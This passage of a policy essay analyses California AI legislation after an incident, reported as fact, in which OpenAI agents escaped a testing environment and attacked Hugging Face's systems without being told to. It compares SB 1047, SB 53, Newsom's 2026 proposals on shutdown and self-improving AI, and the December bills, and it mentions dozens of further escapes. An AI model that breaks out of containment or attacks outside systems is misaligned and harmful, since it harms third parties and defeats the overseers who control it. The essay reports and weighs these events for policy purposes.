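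Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public might not have learned of the attack from it, because the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since an ordinary data breach has little to do with catastrophe. But an agent that attacks a stranger without being told to is much closer to the dangers the law was written for.

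### Whether SB 1047 would have done better

Wiener still defended SB 53 in July, telling KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a "meaningful and impactful" bill. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was running for Congress on his record and stood to benefit from being proved right, so the text of SB 1047 is better evidence of what it would have covered.

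Wiener was probably right about reporting. The bill's final text defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of several ways, including a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. The attack fits the first description and the agents' escape arguably fits the second. Neither description required anyone to be hurt. OpenAI would have had 72 hours after learning of the incident to tell the Attorney General. It could have argued that the attack revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it, but it would have been taking a chance by not reporting on that basis.

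It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill would have required developers to assess a model's dangers and add safeguards before using it for anything beyond training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI was still evaluating its models, so these duties might not have applied yet. The Attorney General could have argued that a hacking test with the filters off is reasonable only if the company can contain it.

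One of the duties SB 1047 would have imposed before training was to be able to shut the model down. That would have helped only after someone noticed the attack, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI (which co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice), emphasised the mandatory audits. Their timing weakens his argument, because the first audits were due during 2026 and an auditor might not have finished one by July. However, a mandatory audit later in the year could have examined the safeguards that METR agreed not to examine.

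If the compute to train one of the models cost $500 million, OpenAI could have faced a $50 million penalty for a first violation of SB 1047, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. But SB 1047 would have required the Attorney General to link the violation to harm or an imminent risk, which SB 53 does not. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the attack.

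### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, exactly two years after its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

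OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that definition well. An agent that shut down a power station would be far more dangerous, but it might not fit the definition if it touched no confidential information. The changes Constantin describes also do not include compulsory audits or liability for harm.

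The request would have placed little burden on OpenAI, which had already disclosed its own incident. A new duty would have bound competitors that had disclosed nothing. KQED had pointed out in July that silence from companies such as Google DeepMind and xAI did not prove that their models had never escaped.

In 2024 OpenAI had cited its voluntary commitments as evidence of progress without SB 1047, an argument that was much harder to make after another company discovered OpenAI's agents in its systems. Self-interest does not fully explain why OpenAI turned to a state, since its main objection in 2024 was that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. A new fear of AI does not fully explain it either, because Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

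### Newsom's order and the new verification laws

Governor Newsom's office at first defended its record. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that its questions about the veto overlooked SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On 18 September, nine days after the article appeared, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend updates.

Newsom wanted proposals for external safety evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). The proposals would also require companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and have a "kill switch" for emergencies. SB 1047 had contained some version of most of these measures. Newsom gave the agencies until 16 November and suggested that he might call a special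 session, in which legislators meet outside their normal calendar on a particular subject.

The order also told agencies to speed up work on two laws that Newsom had recently signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. California became the third state with a recognised framework for auditing AI, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These laws help to establish who can credibly check a company's claims. The order asked the agencies how to go further and require every frontier developer to submit to such checks.

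Independent assessment is hard to arrange when so few people understand frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, called SB 53 "a critical first step" but recommended stronger outside assessment and better information about serious incidents. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's 2025 expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the writers, now works at OpenAI. Their moves do not discredit the report, but they show why a registry of auditors needs rules about who pays the auditors and where they worked before.

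### The November proposals compared with SB 1047

The agencies' 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it. The table compares SB 1047 with the main proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

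| Provision | Final SB 1047 | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | All AI companies, for the baseline standards |
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own protocol and must take reasonable care | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | An audit every year from 2026 | Independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment |
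| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control; a court can order it | Companies need verified shutdown plans; the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for incidents that raise the risk of critical harm | More kinds of incident than under SB 53 |
| Self-improving AI | No specific provision | Power to cap its development and use |
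| Damages | The Attorney General can seek them | Not in the governor's announcement |

The proposals require more trust in state officials than SB 1047 did. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that a state office would not know what an adequate safety protocol contained. Under the November plan, the state would decide the minimum itself. An official could also order a company to switch off a model that millions of customers use. Misjudging an emergency would do great damage, and hesitating could make the power useless.

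Applying the baseline standards to all AI companies would address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 did not cover small models. It could also burden startups directly, which SB 1047 did not do, unless legislators set lighter duties for small developers, as they did in SB 53.

The cap, which has no counterpart in SB 1047, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Under the report's proposal, the state would hold the power to impose a cap in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. This is milder than the ban that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, praised the report for including. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, quotes the report as saying "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign wants the cap to start now because it fears that the danger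 will become clear too late.

Newsom leaves office in January, so most of this would fall to his successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Companies "do not get to grade their own safety", he said, and the public's trust "is earned through verification, not pinky promises". The Future of Life Institute made almost the same complaint about SB 1047's self-assessments in spring 2024.

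Wiener will not be in the state Senate to write the new law, because San Francisco voters elected him to Pelosi's seat in Congress in November. He defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi preferred. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had supported him with hundreds of thousands of dollars, although OpenAI had opposed his first bill. His victory is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, since he had represented the city in Sacramento for years and the campaign covered many other subjects.

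### Whether risk estimates or trust changed

In November, Newsom's office cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments, and warned that people could lose control of AI development. Newsom himself complained that President Trump had left regulation to the companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

The incidents could have changed the governor's estimate of the danger, his trust in companies, or both. If a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and its developer has a 10 per cent chance of failing to contain such a model, the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent. Doubling either figure raises it to 2 per cent, so we couldn't tell from his decision to regulate which of the two he had revised.

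Newsom's choice of remedy is more informative. His agencies proposed outside testing at every stage, standards that companies could not write for themselves, and a shutdown power that did not depend on a company's consent. These proposals make most sense for someone who both fears the technology and doubts the companies. A governor who had grown more afraid of the models but still trusted their makers could have funded research or asked the companies to report more.

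Newsom had apparently lost confidence in the alternatives to state oversight. Trump had made his opposition to regulation clear before Newsom issued his order, and on 29 September, after the order, Trump signed a voluntary safety pact with AI executives. Nothing suggests that Newsom had gained confidence in state officials. He had not criticised them in 2024, and SB 53's reporting system had just failed to cover a major incident.

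Newsom may also have acted out of political interest. Kuang described the order as a response to growing public alarm, and blaming Trump is useful to a Democrat with national ambitions. Newsom will also have left office before companies start to complain about the costs. But the proposals would have been an odd choice for a governor trying mainly to please technology donors.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the House Democrats who had asked for the 2024 veto, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Most of the others declined to comment or did not reply. Khanna wanted a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the attack. In August 2024, he had not specified which level of government should act. The incidents made it harder to call the risks hypothetical, but they did not settle whether California or Congress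 should address those risks.

### Who still objects

Many founders and investors still prefer to let the industry police itself. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, they were "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press story. They were enthusiastic despite months of reports about agents meddling with government websites and healthcare data. They may think the danger is manageable, distrust regulators or expect to make more money without rules.

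Chamber of Progress had argued against regulation on economic grounds in January, before the attack on Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said that revenue from Nvidia's rising share price had once moved California's budget outlook from deficit to surplus. He could not understand why legislators would "harm the golden goose", according to Claims Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026). OpenAI is among the group's backers, so the company's August request may not mean that it supports regulation in general.

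A free-market objection from the same period is that the technology changes too fast for legislation. In *Gov. Newsom can harness AI to improve California’s government without limiting innovation*, the Reason Foundation predicted that laws written in 2026 would be out of date before they took effect, and argued that most companies were already working on safety. SB 53 failed to cover a major incident within its first year, but technical progress was not the only reason. Legislators had also deliberately narrowed its reporting rules.

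The claim about companies' own efforts has also become less convincing. KQED reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. The finding came from the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for regulation, but readers can check it against the companies' published policies.

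### The bills of December

In late November Newsom said he was "ready to go" on new AI laws but needed legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that on 1 December he instead announced he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws that legislators had drafted but not yet passed.

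Members introduced several AI bills on 7 December, when the new legislature convened for its regular session. Together, the bills would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Bonta and a state senator also presented a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

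The next day, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, reviewed two of the bills in *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He described AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan, as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, who voted for SB 1047 after Lofgren had asked him to stop it, is a co-author of AB 1. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, is much more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research and development, set a minimum for safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could adjust the limits over time.

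Mowshowitz endorsed both bills, though he wrote that a year earlier he would have rejected one like SB 27 because he feared the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He still sees that risk, but he now believes that self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that waiting is more dangerous. He changed his position because he thought the danger had grown, not because he came to trust the officials who would apply the law.
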